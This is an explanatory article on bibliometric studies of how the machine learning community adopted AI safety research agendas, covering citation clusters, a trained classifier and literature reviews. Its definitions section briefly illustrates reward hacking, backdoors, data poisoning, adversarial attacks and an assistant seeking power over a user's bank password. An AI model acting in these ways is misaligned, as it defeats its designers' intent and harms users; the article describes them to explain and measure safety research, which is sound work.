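# Which parts of AI safety research the machine learning community took up: the bibliometric evidence

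## The research agendas and how adoption can be measured

AI safety research is technical work on finding and preventing unintended or harmful behaviour in artificial intelligence systems. Most of it concerns machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn tasks from data or from trial and error. The field has no fixed boundary. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), an early survey of the field for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls the term "AI safety" a "fuzzy catch-all".

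Since 2016, groups of researchers have published broad agendas, lists of open safety problems meant to attract other machine learning researchers. A problem is adopted when researchers outside the group that first proposed it work on it. Most of the evidence on adoption comes from bibliometrics, the study of a research field through its publications, citations and authors. Conference papers are especially important because machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, chiefly NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

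### Five problems from 2016

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, addressed working machine learning researchers. The six authors came from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and UC Berkeley. They confined themselves to accidents, meaning cases where a designer had one task in mind and the resulting system did something harmful and unexpected. Much public discussion at the time dwelt on superintelligent machines. The authors thought researchers could study accidents productively without such scenarios, and they proposed experiments for every problem on their list. Several of the problems arise in reinforcement learning, where a system (the "agent") tries out actions and learns from a numerical reward. An imaginary office-cleaning robot illustrates all five:

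- **Negative side effects** are damage to things that the agent's goal leaves out. The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking** means collecting the reward in a way that defeats its purpose. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess disables its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight** is the problem of training a system when people can check only a little of what it does. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it cannot ask the staff about every object.
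- **Safe exploration** means learning by trial and error without disastrous trials. The robot may experiment with mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift** is a difference between the conditions of training and the conditions of use. Habits that work in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Earlier research had covered these problems unevenly. Amodei and colleagues judged safe exploration to be arguably the most studied of the five and found less prior work on side effects and reward hacking. They listed privacy, fairness, security and transparency as related problems outside the five. Toner and Acharya treat both attacks on models and transparency (under the name interpretability) as safety research, so later counts can include work outside the 2016 paper's five problems. The 2016 paper mentions adversarial examples, inputs deliberately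 altered so that a model gets them wrong, mainly as a way an agent might fool a learned reward. Toner and Acharya credit two earlier papers, from 2014 and 2015, with introducing the idea. The later boom in research on adversarial examples is therefore weak evidence that the 2016 agenda itself persuaded anyone.

### Four areas from 2021

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, 2021) has a wider scope than the 2016 paper, which John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt also co-wrote. It covers four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment, and systemic safety, which was originally called external safety. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) attributes the wider scope to monitoring and systemic effects. A footnote illustrates the areas with a wet floor: young adults are less likely than the elderly to come to harm on it (robustness), warning signs keep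 people off it (monitoring), and a fan dries it sooner (systemic safety). In the same scheme, alignment makes the system itself less hazardous.

Robustness means keeping a model's behaviour reliable under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. *Adversarial robustness* concerns deliberate attacks, such as a few stickers that make a driving system read a stop sign as a speed limit. Robustness to *black swans and tail risks* concerns rare, unplanned events, such as a traffic officer holding a stop sign upside down, which the car should ignore.

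Monitoring covers tools that help people notice trouble:

- *Anomaly detection*, also called out-of-distribution detection, means recognising inputs unlike the training data. A plant-identification app should flag a photograph of a dog instead of naming a flower.
- *Calibration* makes a model's stated confidence match its record, so that it rains on 70% of the days for which the model gives a 70% chance of rain.
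- *Honesty* means asserting only what the model in some sense holds to be true. An assistant that has no idea when the last train leaves should admit it.
- *Hidden functionality* includes backdoors, or trojans. A face-recognition lock may work normally until an intruder wears one particular piece of jewellery. It also includes abilities that designers did not expect, such as the arithmetic that larger versions of the language model GPT-3 picked up without explicit teaching.

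The alignment area is about giving systems the right goals and getting them to act on those goals. *Value learning* tries to capture what people care about, such as whether a video site leaves its users better off, not just how long they watch. *Translating values into action* is a separate step, because a shopping assistant that can recognise a sales trick as unfair may still use it. *Proxy gaming* is close to reward hacking, and an everyday example is a student who protects a grade average by choosing easy courses. *Value clarification* would use AI to help with unsettled moral questions, such as how to distribute scarce vaccines fairly. *Unintended consequences* covers side effects and unwanted intermediate goals, including the pursuit of power. *Power-averseness* research would prevent, for example, a calendar assistant from trying to obtain the user's bank password.

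Systemic safety applies machine learning to the environment in which AI operates. One branch is *cybersecurity*, which includes programs that find and patch security holes in software. Another, *informed decision making*, covers forecasting and advisory tools for leaders in a crisis.

Later studies also use three labels that cut across these headings. Interpretability is research into how a model works internally or why it gave an output, such as why it refused someone a loan. Reward learning means using human behaviour or feedback to infer what a system should aim for. For example, a household robot might watch how a family loads the dishwasher. Machine ethics means trying to build or test a system's ability to represent and apply moral considerations, such as whether a chatbot recognises that breaking a promise to a friend needs a good reason.

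Research agendas change their headings over time, so a count of papers by label over a decade partly measures changes in vocabulary. Safe exploration, perhaps the best-studied of the 2016 problems, has no heading of its own in the 2021 agenda. Scalable oversight has none there either, but it is a main category in *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. In that taxonomy it includes debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human can judge, whereas the 2016 discussion centred on agents that see their reward only some of the time.

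### What was already popular in 2022

In an appendix to the June 2022 version of their agenda, Hendrycks and colleagues rated how neglected each problem was, based on its presence at leading conferences. Hendrycks and Woodside (2022), in the fifth post of their series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, covered many of the same problems for readers concerned with existential risk, the danger that AI permanently destroys humanity's prospects. They wrote that adversarial robustness was well known in the broader machine learning community, that honesty was well known among AI safety researchers, and that power-averseness and moral decision-making were extremely neglected.

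| Topic | Presence at leading conferences, per Hendrycks and colleagues | People working on it, per Hendrycks and Woodside |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Among the ten most researched topics | Numerous researchers |
| Interpretability ("transparency") | No separate rating | A large, well-funded community |
| Calibration | Some attention (rated together with honesty) | Many people |
| Anomaly detection | Some attention | Many researchers |
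| Honesty | Some attention (rated together with calibration) | A new area |
| Moral decision-making | Some attention (nearest heading: translating values into action) | A handful |
| Power-averseness | Few papers (part of unintended consequences) | A handful |
| Value clarification | Few papers | Nobody |

These ratings are insiders' estimates, and the raters had a stake in them because Hendrycks and Woodside were developing ways to limit the power of models. The ratings also depend on how the topics are divided. Calibration and honesty together got a middling rating in the agenda, but when the 2022 post separated them, calibration was among the least neglected topics and honesty among the most neglected. Some problems within the heavily studied topics also received little attention. Most work on adversarial robustness allowed the attacker only small changes to an input, and few researchers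 studied kinds of attack that were unknown in advance.

The judgements are still useful as a baseline. A high count of adversarial robustness papers after 2022 would show that a popular topic stayed popular, while even a modest count in machine ethics would be a change. Topics can also lose attention. Hendrycks, commenting on the 2021 agenda in the *Alignment Newsletter*, observed that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from observed behaviour, had gone from very popular to neglected, perhaps because progress was hard.

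### Four signs of adoption

The number of papers on a topic is the easiest measure of adoption to collect, but it is easy to misread because machine learning as a whole has grown so quickly. A topic's share corrects for that growth by dividing the number of papers on the topic by all papers in the same corpus and year. The share falls whenever the topic grows more slowly than the corpus, even if the number of papers on the topic rises. *The state of global AI safety research*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), estimates that about 30,000 safety-related articles were published from 2017 to 2022. It reports that output was growing fast but remained "a drop in the bucket" of AI research.

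Citations indicate whether other researchers use the work. Hendrycks and Woodside used them to compare two topics. The most cited paper in anomaly detection had a little over 1,000 citations, while one in adversarial robustness had more than 10,000. But this compares single papers, and one famous paper can make a small field look big. Older papers have also had longer to collect citations, and some citations are only passing mentions.

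Authorship is the sign closest to the definition of adoption, because it shows whether people outside the founding groups have started to do the work. It also takes the most work to measure. Someone has to decide who the founders were, which is hard when they move between laboratories and train students who publish elsewhere. For a topic older than the agendas, such as anomaly detection, the people who wrote the agendas are the wrong group to count as founders.

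An invented example shows how signs of adoption can conflict. Suppose a conference accepts 2,000 papers in one year and 10,000 five years later. Two small groups have each introduced a topic there: "glare detection", which means noticing when sunlight has blinded a camera, and "promise keeping", which means getting an assistant to do what it told the user it would do.

| Sign | Glare detection | Promise keeping |
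|---|---|---|
| Papers | 40 → 120 | 4 → 40 |
| Share of all papers | 2% → 1.2% | 0.2% → 0.4% |
| Citations received in the year | 400 → 3,000 | 20 → 600 |
| Papers with no author from the founding group | 10 → 90 | 0 → 2 |

Glare detection's share of conference papers fell because the conference grew fivefold and the topic only threefold, but outsiders now write three quarters of the papers on it. Promise keeping doubled its share almost entirely through its founders, who wrote or co-wrote 38 of its 40 papers. A ranking by growth in share would put promise keeping first, although glare detection is the topic that other people adopted.

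### Topics that spread without the name

Researchers can work on a problem from a safety agenda without using the word "safety" or thinking about it. Often the work has other benefits. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that progress on their main proposal for scalable oversight would probably help reinforcement learning in general. Toner and Acharya found that much research on reward learning had other motives, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. Other topics developed in communities with their own vocabulary. Hendrycks and Woodside remarked in 2022 that the field studying trojans, then about five years old, was not commonly associated with safety.

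Part of the effect was deliberate. Hendrycks wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety problems, and he expected to win them over with interesting problems and prestige rather than philosophical argument. He and his co-authors therefore avoided phrases such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and mostly left the risk of human extinction implicit. In the agenda, they compared machine learning with engineering, where people ask for bridges rather than "safe bridges" because they take safety for granted. If the same happened in machine learning, researchers would use the word "safety" less as safety work became more common.

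Counting only papers that carry the safety label misses researchers who took up the problem under another name, while counting every paper on the topic includes researchers who would have written the same paper if no agenda had existed. Which error is worse depends on whether the aim is to measure work on a problem or concern about safety, and one can change without the other.

AI safety has no standard journal and no single category in the leading research repositories, according to ETO's *How we define AI safety*, so ETO's staff wrote their own definition. Keywords are an unreliable way to find safety papers. CSET's *Who Cares About Trust* found the terms "reliability", "safety" and "robustness" scattered widely across AI research, while citation links turned up relevant papers that used none of the expected terms. Toner and Acharya left "distributional shift" off their keyword list because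 researchers use the phrase in so many areas of machine learning. A paper on distributional shift, one of the five problems of 2016, could therefore enter their count only through another keyword or its citations.

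## Citation clusters: the 2022 CSET study and the Map of Science

Citation links avoid part of the keyword problem. A paper on fooling image classifiers will usually cite earlier papers on the same topic, whatever terms its authors use. An algorithm can use such links to sort papers into research clusters without anyone naming the topics in advance. CSET's *Creating a Map of Science and Measuring the Role of AI* defines a cluster as a group of publications that cite one another more than they cite publications in other clusters.

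Toner and Acharya searched CSET's citation clusters, which cover all of science, for three kinds of safety research: robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Their results, published in February 2022, describe the field around 2020, before chatbots changed what many safety researchers work on.

### How papers become clusters

*AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021) described the method behind these clusters. CSET merged four databases of publications and removed duplicates. About 55 million of the remaining articles both cited another article and were cited at least once. These articles formed a network with 1.4 billion citation links. The Leiden algorithm divided the network into groups, searching for the division with the highest modularity. Modularity is roughly the share of links that fall inside groups, minus the share that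 would fall there if the links were random.

Suppose six papers have seven citation links. Three papers are about stickers that fool driving systems, and three are about explaining loan refusals. Each paper is linked to the other two in its trio, which makes six links, and the seventh link connects the trios. If the algorithm makes each trio a group, six of the seven links, or 86%, fall inside groups. About 50% of random links between the same papers would do so, so the modularity is 0.86 − 0.50 = 0.36. If the algorithm puts all six papers in one group, both shares are 100% and the modularity is zero.

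CSET then added about 50 million more articles through whatever citations or references they had, which allowed it to include new papers that nobody had cited yet. This produced 127,000 clusters. Each article went into only one cluster, even if it belonged to two topics. Toner and Acharya warned that some reward-learning papers might therefore be in a general cluster on reinforcement learning, where their study would miss them.

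CSET also estimated the share of AI papers in each cluster. Its staff trained a classifier on papers from the preprint server arXiv, which carry subject labels such as "machine learning", and used it to identify AI papers among English-language papers from 2010 onwards. Toner and Acharya considered only clusters in which at least half the papers were AI papers, a strict test that favours technical work. According to CSET's *Locating AI Research in the Map of Science*, 95% of the clusters with 50–75% AI papers belonged to computer science, compared with 59% of those with 10–25%.

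### From 42 candidate clusters to eight

Toner and Acharya narrowed the clusters down in four steps:

1. They drew up 25 search terms for the three areas and for AI safety in general. Their starting points were a blog post by the AI company DeepMind, a list of research topics from the funder Open Philanthropy, and a 2018 literature review. The terms ranged from "transparency" to "wireheading", which means that an AI system tampers with its own reward signal.
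2. They listed the clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a search term and at least 50% were AI papers. There were 42.
3. They read the titles of 20 to 30 recent papers from each cluster, choosing papers with many citations, papers with many links to the rest of the cluster, and reviews. This removed 29 clusters on other subjects, such as spelling correction and electronic health records, and left 13.
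4. They read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each of the 13 and estimated what proportion of the cluster was relevant to safety. Eight clusters reached 40% or more.

The 5% threshold was deliberately low so that it would include clusters where most authors used other words. Reading the clusters afterwards removed the false matches. One of the final eight dealt largely with backdoors and data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data), although neither was a search term. Toner and Acharya also searched with Chinese translations of their terms and found no further clusters.

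The 40% cut-off mattered little. The five clusters that failed it had between 12% and 28% relevant papers, while every cluster that passed had at least 56%. All five were candidates for interpretability, which Toner and Acharya found much harder to delimit than robustness. For example, they rejected a cluster on language-processing models in which some papers studied how the models represent language and others tried to make them perform better. The relevant papers in all five rejected clusters would have added only about 530 to the interpretability count.

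### How many papers each area had

The eight clusters held 15,197 papers, some of which had nothing to do with safety. Multiplying the size of each cluster by its estimated relevance gives a better idea of how much safety research there was. The figures in brackets come from the appendix to Toner and Acharya's study, which differs from the main text on two clusters.

| Area | Subject of the cluster | Papers | Estimated relevance | Relevant papers |
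|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% | 4,230 |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, data poisoning and backdoors | 967 | 82% | 793 |
| Robustness | Testing and verifying machine learning systems | 781 | 79% | 617 |
| Interpretability | Making models, especially neural networks, easier to understand | 3,521 | 86% | 3,028 |
| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% | 1,172 |
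| Reward learning | Robots that learn from people and work with them | 2,252 | 68% | 1,531 |
| Reward learning | Inverse reinforcement learning and human feedback | 1,352 | 81% (56%) | 1,095 (757) |
| Reward learning | Ways for people to teach robots | 435 | 62% (59%) | 270 (257) |

The totals for the three areas are:

| Area | All papers | Relevant papers, using the main text | Relevant papers, using the appendix |
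|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6,154 | 5,640 | 5,640 |
| Interpretability | 5,004 | 4,200 | 4,200 |
| Reward learning | 4,039 | 2,896 | 2,545 |

Robustness had the most papers on every count, but the raw totals make the areas look more equal than they were. Reward learning had about two thirds as many papers as robustness before the adjustment, about half as many after it, and 45% as many using the appendix figures.

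The two figures for the cluster on inverse reinforcement learning are 25 percentage points apart. That gap is too large to be sampling error, because Toner and Acharya chose their samples to give a margin of about 10 points either way. One of the figures is probably a mistake, and the study does not explain the difference. Using the appendix figure lowers the reward-learning total by 12%, but the cluster still meets the 40% threshold and the order of the three areas stays the same.

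The order also holds within the margin of error. If every robustness estimate were 10 points too high and every interpretability estimate 10 points too low, robustness would still lead, with about 5,020 relevant papers to 4,700. If interpretability were overestimated and reward learning underestimated by the same amount, interpretability would still lead, with 3,700 to 3,300.

Judgements about relevance could change the numbers more. Toner and Acharya hesitated to count "learning from demonstrations", in which a robot watches someone do a task and tries to copy it. They included it, although much of this research did not seem to aim at a richer account of what people want. It made up most of the largest reward-learning cluster, and without that cluster, reward learning would have had about 1,370 relevant papers, a quarter of the robustness total.

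### The dominance of adversarial examples

The cluster devoted almost entirely to adversarial examples contained 72% of the papers in the robustness clusters and was larger than the three reward-learning clusters combined. The other two robustness clusters also included some work on adversarial examples, so in this study "robustness" mostly meant resistance to deliberate attack. Toner and Acharya suggested that the prestige of the topic might have drawn attention away from related problems. Counting papers cannot test this hypothesis, because it does not show what the same researchers would otherwise have studied.

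The robustness clusters had almost no papers before 2014, then grew slowly from about 2015 and very quickly from about 2017. Interpretability also grew rapidly in the second half of the decade. Reward learning had more papers in the early 2010s and grew less sharply later. All three of its clusters belonged to human-robot interaction research, and Toner and Acharya thought it an awkward fit for the label "AI safety".

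The United States published the most in all three areas. Chinese output in robustness rose rapidly between 2018 and 2020, but China lagged much further behind the United States in interpretability, where the European Union was a close second. Toner and Acharya tentatively attribute the EU's strong showing to its 2016 data protection law, widely discussed as a possible source of a legal "right to explanation". If they are right, some of the growth in interpretability research had a legal cause and owed little to any safety agenda.

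Even with this growth, the eight clusters were a tiny part of AI research. Toner and Acharya compared them with all the clusters in which more than half the papers were about AI. Those nearly 2,000 clusters contained over 1.9 million papers, and the eight safety clusters held about 0.8% of those papers. Counting only the relevant papers lowers the share to about 0.7%.

Both percentages leave out safety research in other areas and safety papers scattered through other clusters. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which uses a classifier to label individual articles under a very broad definition of safety, puts the share at about 2%. Looser tests give higher figures. When CSET searched in 2023 for any of 13 terms connected with trustworthy AI, including "privacy" and "reliable", 14% of AI papers matched.

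### Where the 2016 agenda ended up

Amodei and colleagues' *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was outside the eight clusters, in a ninth that Toner and Acharya came across during their search and described in an appendix. This cluster had 1,268 papers on the future of AI, including philosophical work on superintelligence, studies of public opinion, and a small amount of technical safety research. They judged 41% of it relevant to AI safety, enough to pass the 40% test, but they had already excluded it because fewer than half its papers were AI papers.

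The algorithm placed *Concrete Problems*, a paper for machine learning researchers, among general works on AI's future. The paper was the second most cited work in the cluster, far behind Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, a popular book predicting that machines will overtake human intelligence within decades. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*, also books about AI's long-term future, came third and fourth.

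This suggests that the three technical areas did not form around the agenda. The six papers that Toner and Acharya identified as the most cited in those areas also support this, because all appeared between 2000 and 2015. Three were about reward learning, two about adversarial examples and one about interpretability.

However, the evidence is limited because citation counts favour older papers and because each paper goes into exactly one cluster. An agenda cited in many technical areas still appears in only one cluster, and that placement does not show how many researchers in the other clusters read or cited it.

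### What the keywords left out

Toner and Acharya's definition of robustness covered systems operating in conditions unlike those they were trained in, but their search terms for robustness mostly concerned attacks and fail-safe design. They dropped "distributional shift" and did not search for "anomaly detection" or "out-of-distribution". The absence of an anomaly-detection cluster therefore does not show how popular the topic was.

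The same applies to calibration, honesty, side effects and machine ethics, none of which had its own search term. Toner and Acharya did not claim that their three areas covered all of AI safety, and they suggested that later studies add others.

CSET's 2023 study, *Who Cares About Trust*, shows how much the choice of terms matters. It took 13 terms from a US government framework for managing AI risks and looked for clusters in which at least 25% of papers used one of them. It found 18, including four that closely match clusters from the 2022 study: all three on robustness and the larger one on interpretability.

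The new list also had clusters on fairness, privacy and uncertainty estimation, but none on reward learning, which is unsurprising because none of the 13 terms refers to learning goals from people. Someone who read only the 2023 study would therefore not learn about reward learning, which the 2022 study presented as one of the three main areas of safety research.

Changes in vocabulary affect clusters less than they affect keyword counts. The cluster on adversarial attacks began to grow quickly around 2017. During the same period, the share of its papers using at least one of the 13 terms rose from 25% to 57%. Counting only those papers would have overestimated the cluster's growth by a factor of more than two.

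### The map since 2022

The eight clusters in Toner and Acharya's study no longer existed when it was published. In August 2021 CSET had recalculated its Map of Science, the interactive chart of all its clusters, with more data and a more stable method, so Toner and Acharya could only list the closest match for each cluster in the new version.

Recalculating the clusters can change them substantially. Toner and Acharya had found no coherent theme in one of the rejected clusters, which contained some interpretability papers alongside work on negotiation and English classes. The 2023 study listed the closest match to that cluster under explainable AI, with reinforcement learning as the main theme.

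In 2024 ETO, which now maintains the map, searched it for large and fast-growing clusters of safety research. The most prominent covered data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and out-of-distribution detection. Data poisoning and explanation had also featured in the 2022 study, but Toner and Acharya had no search term for out-of-distribution detection.

Some of the difference comes from the method. ETO's *Documentation* for the map says that its "AI safety" filter selects any cluster in which a classifier marks at least 10% of recent articles as safety research. The filter therefore needs no list of topics, but it includes clusters that are mostly about something else.

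ETO's *Red-hot topics in AI research* searched all subjects in the same generation of the map for clusters that had at least 2,000 new articles in five years and were growing faster than 90% of all clusters. Only 39 of nearly 86,000 qualified, and 21 of those contained a lot of AI research. Several of the 21 concerned safety and security problems that people can already observe in working products, such as gender bias in language models, manipulation of face-recognition systems, and models that leak their training data.

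ETO rebuilt the map again in December 2025. ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* explains that relying on citations alone had sometimes grouped articles on very different subjects because one cited another. The new method also compares the wording of titles and abstracts, so two papers on backdoors can now be linked even if neither cites the other. ETO's *Map of Science*, last updated on 15 October 2026, has more than 91,000 clusters. These do not correspond one-to-one to the earlier clusters, so it is impossible to trace Toner and Acharya's clusters directly from 2022 to the present.

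The new map is slow to show new topics. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the cluster dataset, only articles more than 1,000 days old can affect the boundaries between clusters. For the December 2025 version, that means articles from before about March 2023. Each newer article joins the existing cluster it has the strongest links to. If a safety topic became popular after that date, its papers may be spread across older clusters or hidden inside a larger one.

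In 2026 ETO's *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity* examined 84 clusters relevant to both fields. Eight had at least 1,000 new articles in five years and were growing faster than 90% of all clusters. The fastest-growing of these was "Security and Safety of Language Models", a title that a language model wrote from the cluster's keywords and leading papers. Its growth rating of 99.97 means it had grown faster over the past three years than all but about 30 clusters on the map.

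A young topic can have a high growth rating because it started from a small base. The largest of the eight clusters had 5,020 articles in five years and covered privacy and security in federated learning, in which many computers train a shared model without pooling their data. The search covered only topics that overlap with cybersecurity, so it cannot show whether language-model safety was growing faster than interpretability or reward learning.

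## A trained classifier: how ETO counts AI safety research

Counting clusters misses safety papers in clusters on other subjects. ETO's *Research Almanac*, a public dashboard of trends in English-language research on emerging technology, avoids this by classifying each article separately. CSET staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, using ETO's definition of AI safety research, and trained a classifier to label the rest the same way.

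### What the definition includes

ETO counts research as AI safety if it focuses on making AI systems do their intended job under real-world conditions with few harmful side effects. Safety has to be the main subject, so a short impact assessment in an unrelated paper does not count. If the designers' intentions are unclear, the annotators assume the designers did not want anything illegal or widely condemned. A credit-scoring program that discriminates by race therefore counts as failing at its job, even if nobody specified that it should not discriminate.

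| Subject | Usually counts | Usually does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Attacks on models, unfamiliar conditions, noisy data | General gains in accuracy or efficiency |
| Explanation and oversight | Explainability, monitoring, testing of systems in use | Using AI to detect problems elsewhere, such as cyber intrusions |
| Goals and values | Reward specification, alignment, methods for following a stated ethical theory | Arguments about which ethical theory is right |
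| Data | Bias in training data | Most work on privacy |
| Governance | Measures that affect how a deployed system behaves | Much public policy research |
| The field itself | Reviews of safety techniques | Research agendas, polls of researchers, bibliometric studies |

Under these rules, the 2016 and 2021 agendas would not normally count as AI safety research. A paper on adversarial examples counts, regardless of why its authors wrote it. ETO made the definition broad to cover many plausible ideas of what AI safety is.

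### How the classifier works

ETO built the classifier in five steps:

1. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each one as safety research or not. The articles came from AI research in general and from conferences, workshops and repositories with a connection to safety.
2. They added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles and divided the whole set into three parts: 15% for development, 15% for validation and 70% for training.
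3. They wrote 83 labelling functions, simple rules that vote on whether an article is safety research. For example, a rule might vote yes if the title contains "adversarial example". Most of the rules looked for words, patterns, venues or dates, and 14 used groups of articles with similar wording. A rule needed a precision of at least 74% on the development set, which means that at least 74% of its votes had to be right.
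4. They used the rules to give the training articles provisional, or "weak", labels. This produced far more training material than staff could have labelled by hand.
5. They trained a statistical model on the weak labels and ran it over the English-language AI articles in ETO's corpus.

The finished classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. About 73 of every 100 articles it marked as safety research were safety research according to the staff, and it found about 80 of every 100 that it should have found. The wrongly included articles partly offset the missed ones in the total, so if both rates held for the whole literature, the true number of safety articles would be about 92% of the reported number.

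The precision may be lower in practice, because the hand-labelled articles came partly from places where safety papers are common. Safety papers are rare in the literature as a whole, so even a low rate of false positives matters. There were about 1.8 million AI articles outside safety from 2019 to 2024. If the classifier wrongly marked 1% of them as safety research, that would add 18,000 articles, about a third of its total for those years.

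People also disagree about what counts as AI safety research. When other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles, they agreed with the first label 75% of the time. A model trained on such judgements is unlikely to be much more consistent.

Some of the rules used an article's publication year as a clue. If the model learned that recent articles are more likely to be about safety, it will mark more of them, and the reported growth will be somewhat too high.

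### Three releases of the data

ETO has published three sets of figures, each covering six years. The total and share in the last row are calculated from the published country figures.

| Period | Safety articles | Growth from first to last year | Share of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 315% | About 2% |
| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 312% | About 2% |
| 2019–2024 | About 56,000 (derived) | No overall figure | About 3% (derived) |

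For 2019–2024, ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with at least one author from the United States and gives the US share as 21%, which implies a total of about 56,300. China's 6,772 articles and 12% share imply almost the same total. The published percentages are rounded, but the figures for the ten listed countries are consistent only with a total between about 55,000 and 57,500. The same calculation with ETO's figures for all AI research gives about 1.85 million articles, so about 3% of AI articles are safety articles.

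Growth of 315% means annual output more than quadrupled in five years, an average increase of about 33% a year. Robotics research grew by only 54% over the same period, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, though from a much larger base. The first two periods share five years, so the 312% figure does not independently confirm this growth.

The rise from 30,000 to 45,000 articles probably overstates the increase in research. If output had grown steadily, there would have been about 2,200 safety articles in 2017 and 2,900 in 2018. Growth of 312% from 2018 would then mean about 12,000 articles in 2023, so replacing 2017 with 2023 would have added about 10,000 articles to the total, not 15,000. ETO reported an especially large jump in 2023, which may explain some of the difference. Late additions to earlier years may explain some too, as ETO warns that its data for the latest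 two years may be substantially incomplete.

The third release is harder to compare with the others because the corpus changed. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* explains that ETO dropped the Web of Science database, which removed about 7% of publications, and corrected many authors' affiliations. The loss was fairly even across fields, so it should not have changed the share of safety research much. The corrections seem to have changed country figures substantially. The second release implied about 13,500 safety articles with US authors, but the third lists only 11,829 for a period one year later, even though US output was growing.

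The third release itself contains better evidence that the share rose. Nine countries appear in both its safety table and its table for all AI research, and in all nine, safety research grew faster than AI research overall. In the United States, safety research grew by 66% and AI research overall by 35%. In China, the figures were 365% and 119%.

All these totals exclude unpublished work and articles published only in Chinese. *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, Semafor's news report on the first release, added that technology companies would say safety is part of their ordinary work.

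### Do safety papers receive more citations?

In the first release, safety articles averaged 33 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles overall. In the second, the averages were 28 and 16. A few highly cited papers could account for the difference.

Safety articles from 2019–2024 with US authors averaged 48.1 citations. Of these articles, 1,643 (14%) were among the most cited 10% of all safety articles from their year. They averaged 235.3 citations and received 68% of all citations to the US articles. The other 10,186 averaged about 18.

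Citations are just as uneven in AI research generally, however. Without the most cited articles, US research averages about 18 citations per article for safety and 11 for all AI, and Chinese research averages about 14 and 9. A few famous papers therefore raise the safety average greatly, but they do not explain why safety articles are cited more than other AI research.

The age of the articles does not explain the lead either. Safety research has grown faster than AI research, so its articles tend to be newer, which should lower their average. This probably also explains part of the fall from 33 to 28, since the second release added many articles from 2023. Rapid growth also tends to raise the average, because many new papers cite a small number of older ones.

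Some of the lead is due to where the authors work. US authors, whose AI papers are generally highly cited, contributed to 21% of safety articles but only 14% of AI articles. Comparing articles within a country removes that effect, and the gap is then often smaller. In the United Kingdom, safety articles average 37.8 citations, compared with 34.2 for all AI articles.

Subfields also differ in how much their authors cite. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that medical applications make up roughly 10% of AI research, and a paper on reading X-rays has a different audience from one on fooling image classifiers. A fairer test would compare safety papers with other machine learning papers from the same year and kind of venue.

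### Why one total cannot show which subfields spread

Many combinations of growth in individual topics could produce total growth of 315%. Suppose explainability made up 60% of safety articles in 2017. The total would grow by 315% if explainability grew a little more than sixfold and the other topics did not grow, or if every topic slightly more than quadrupled.

ETO's figures for a related topic, *adversarial machine learning*, suggest that subfields can move in different directions. US output on that topic fell by 9% from 2019 to 2024, while US output on AI safety rose by 66%. However, some articles on adversarial machine learning fall outside the safety total, since ETO lists 8,984 with Chinese authors on that topic's page and only 6,772 on the AI safety page. The topic may include some work on generative adversarial networks, which produce images and other data, and that work is not usually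 about safety.

ETO also publishes the classifier's results for individual articles in OpenAlex, an open database of research. The results mark each AI article "true" or "false" for AI safety but don't give a subfield. To count subfields, someone would have to sort tens of thousands of articles by another method and check the classifier's accuracy for each topic. Even with an overall recall of 80%, recall could be much lower for a small topic with unusual vocabulary, such as power-averseness.

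### Keyword searches and literature reviews

Three smaller studies did divide safety research into topics or themes. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) used a separate keyword search for each topic. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) read papers and sorted them by the risk they addressed. In *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025) analysed publications that used the phrase "AI safety" or "safe AI".

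| Study | Documents | Period | Main themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues | At least 3,052 | 1985–2019 | Interpretability, followed by AI ethics and adversarial robustness |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 383 | Up to November 2023 | Noise and outliers, followed by lack of monitoring |
| Azmi and colleagues | 608 | 1995 to June 2025 | Reinforcement learning, adversarial attacks, ethics and governance, long-term risk |

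The first figure is a minimum, because it is the number of documents in that study with "machine learning" as a keyword.

Juric and colleagues adjusted their searches until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant. Interpretability contributed most to the field's growth. Value alignment grew strongly from a low level, while reward hacking and interruptibility (whether people can safely stop a system) received less attention. But some searches were much stricter than others. A robustness paper only had to contain "adversarial examples", whereas a fairness paper also had to contain "ethics", which a technical paper on biased classifiers may never use.

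Interpretability may lead in that study partly because of research older than the safety agendas. "Decision trees" was a keyword of 1,017 documents and "fuzzy systems" of 929. Both are long-established techniques, and people can often read their rules directly, unlike a neural network's calculations.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh started with 2,666 papers from two databases and 117 found by following references from influential papers, and kept 383 after reading them. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data. Adversarial attacks ranked sixth of eight risk types, although adversarial examples had dominated Toner and Acharya's robustness clusters. "Undesirable behaviour", which included theoretical work on agents that modify themselves and on existential risk, ranked last.

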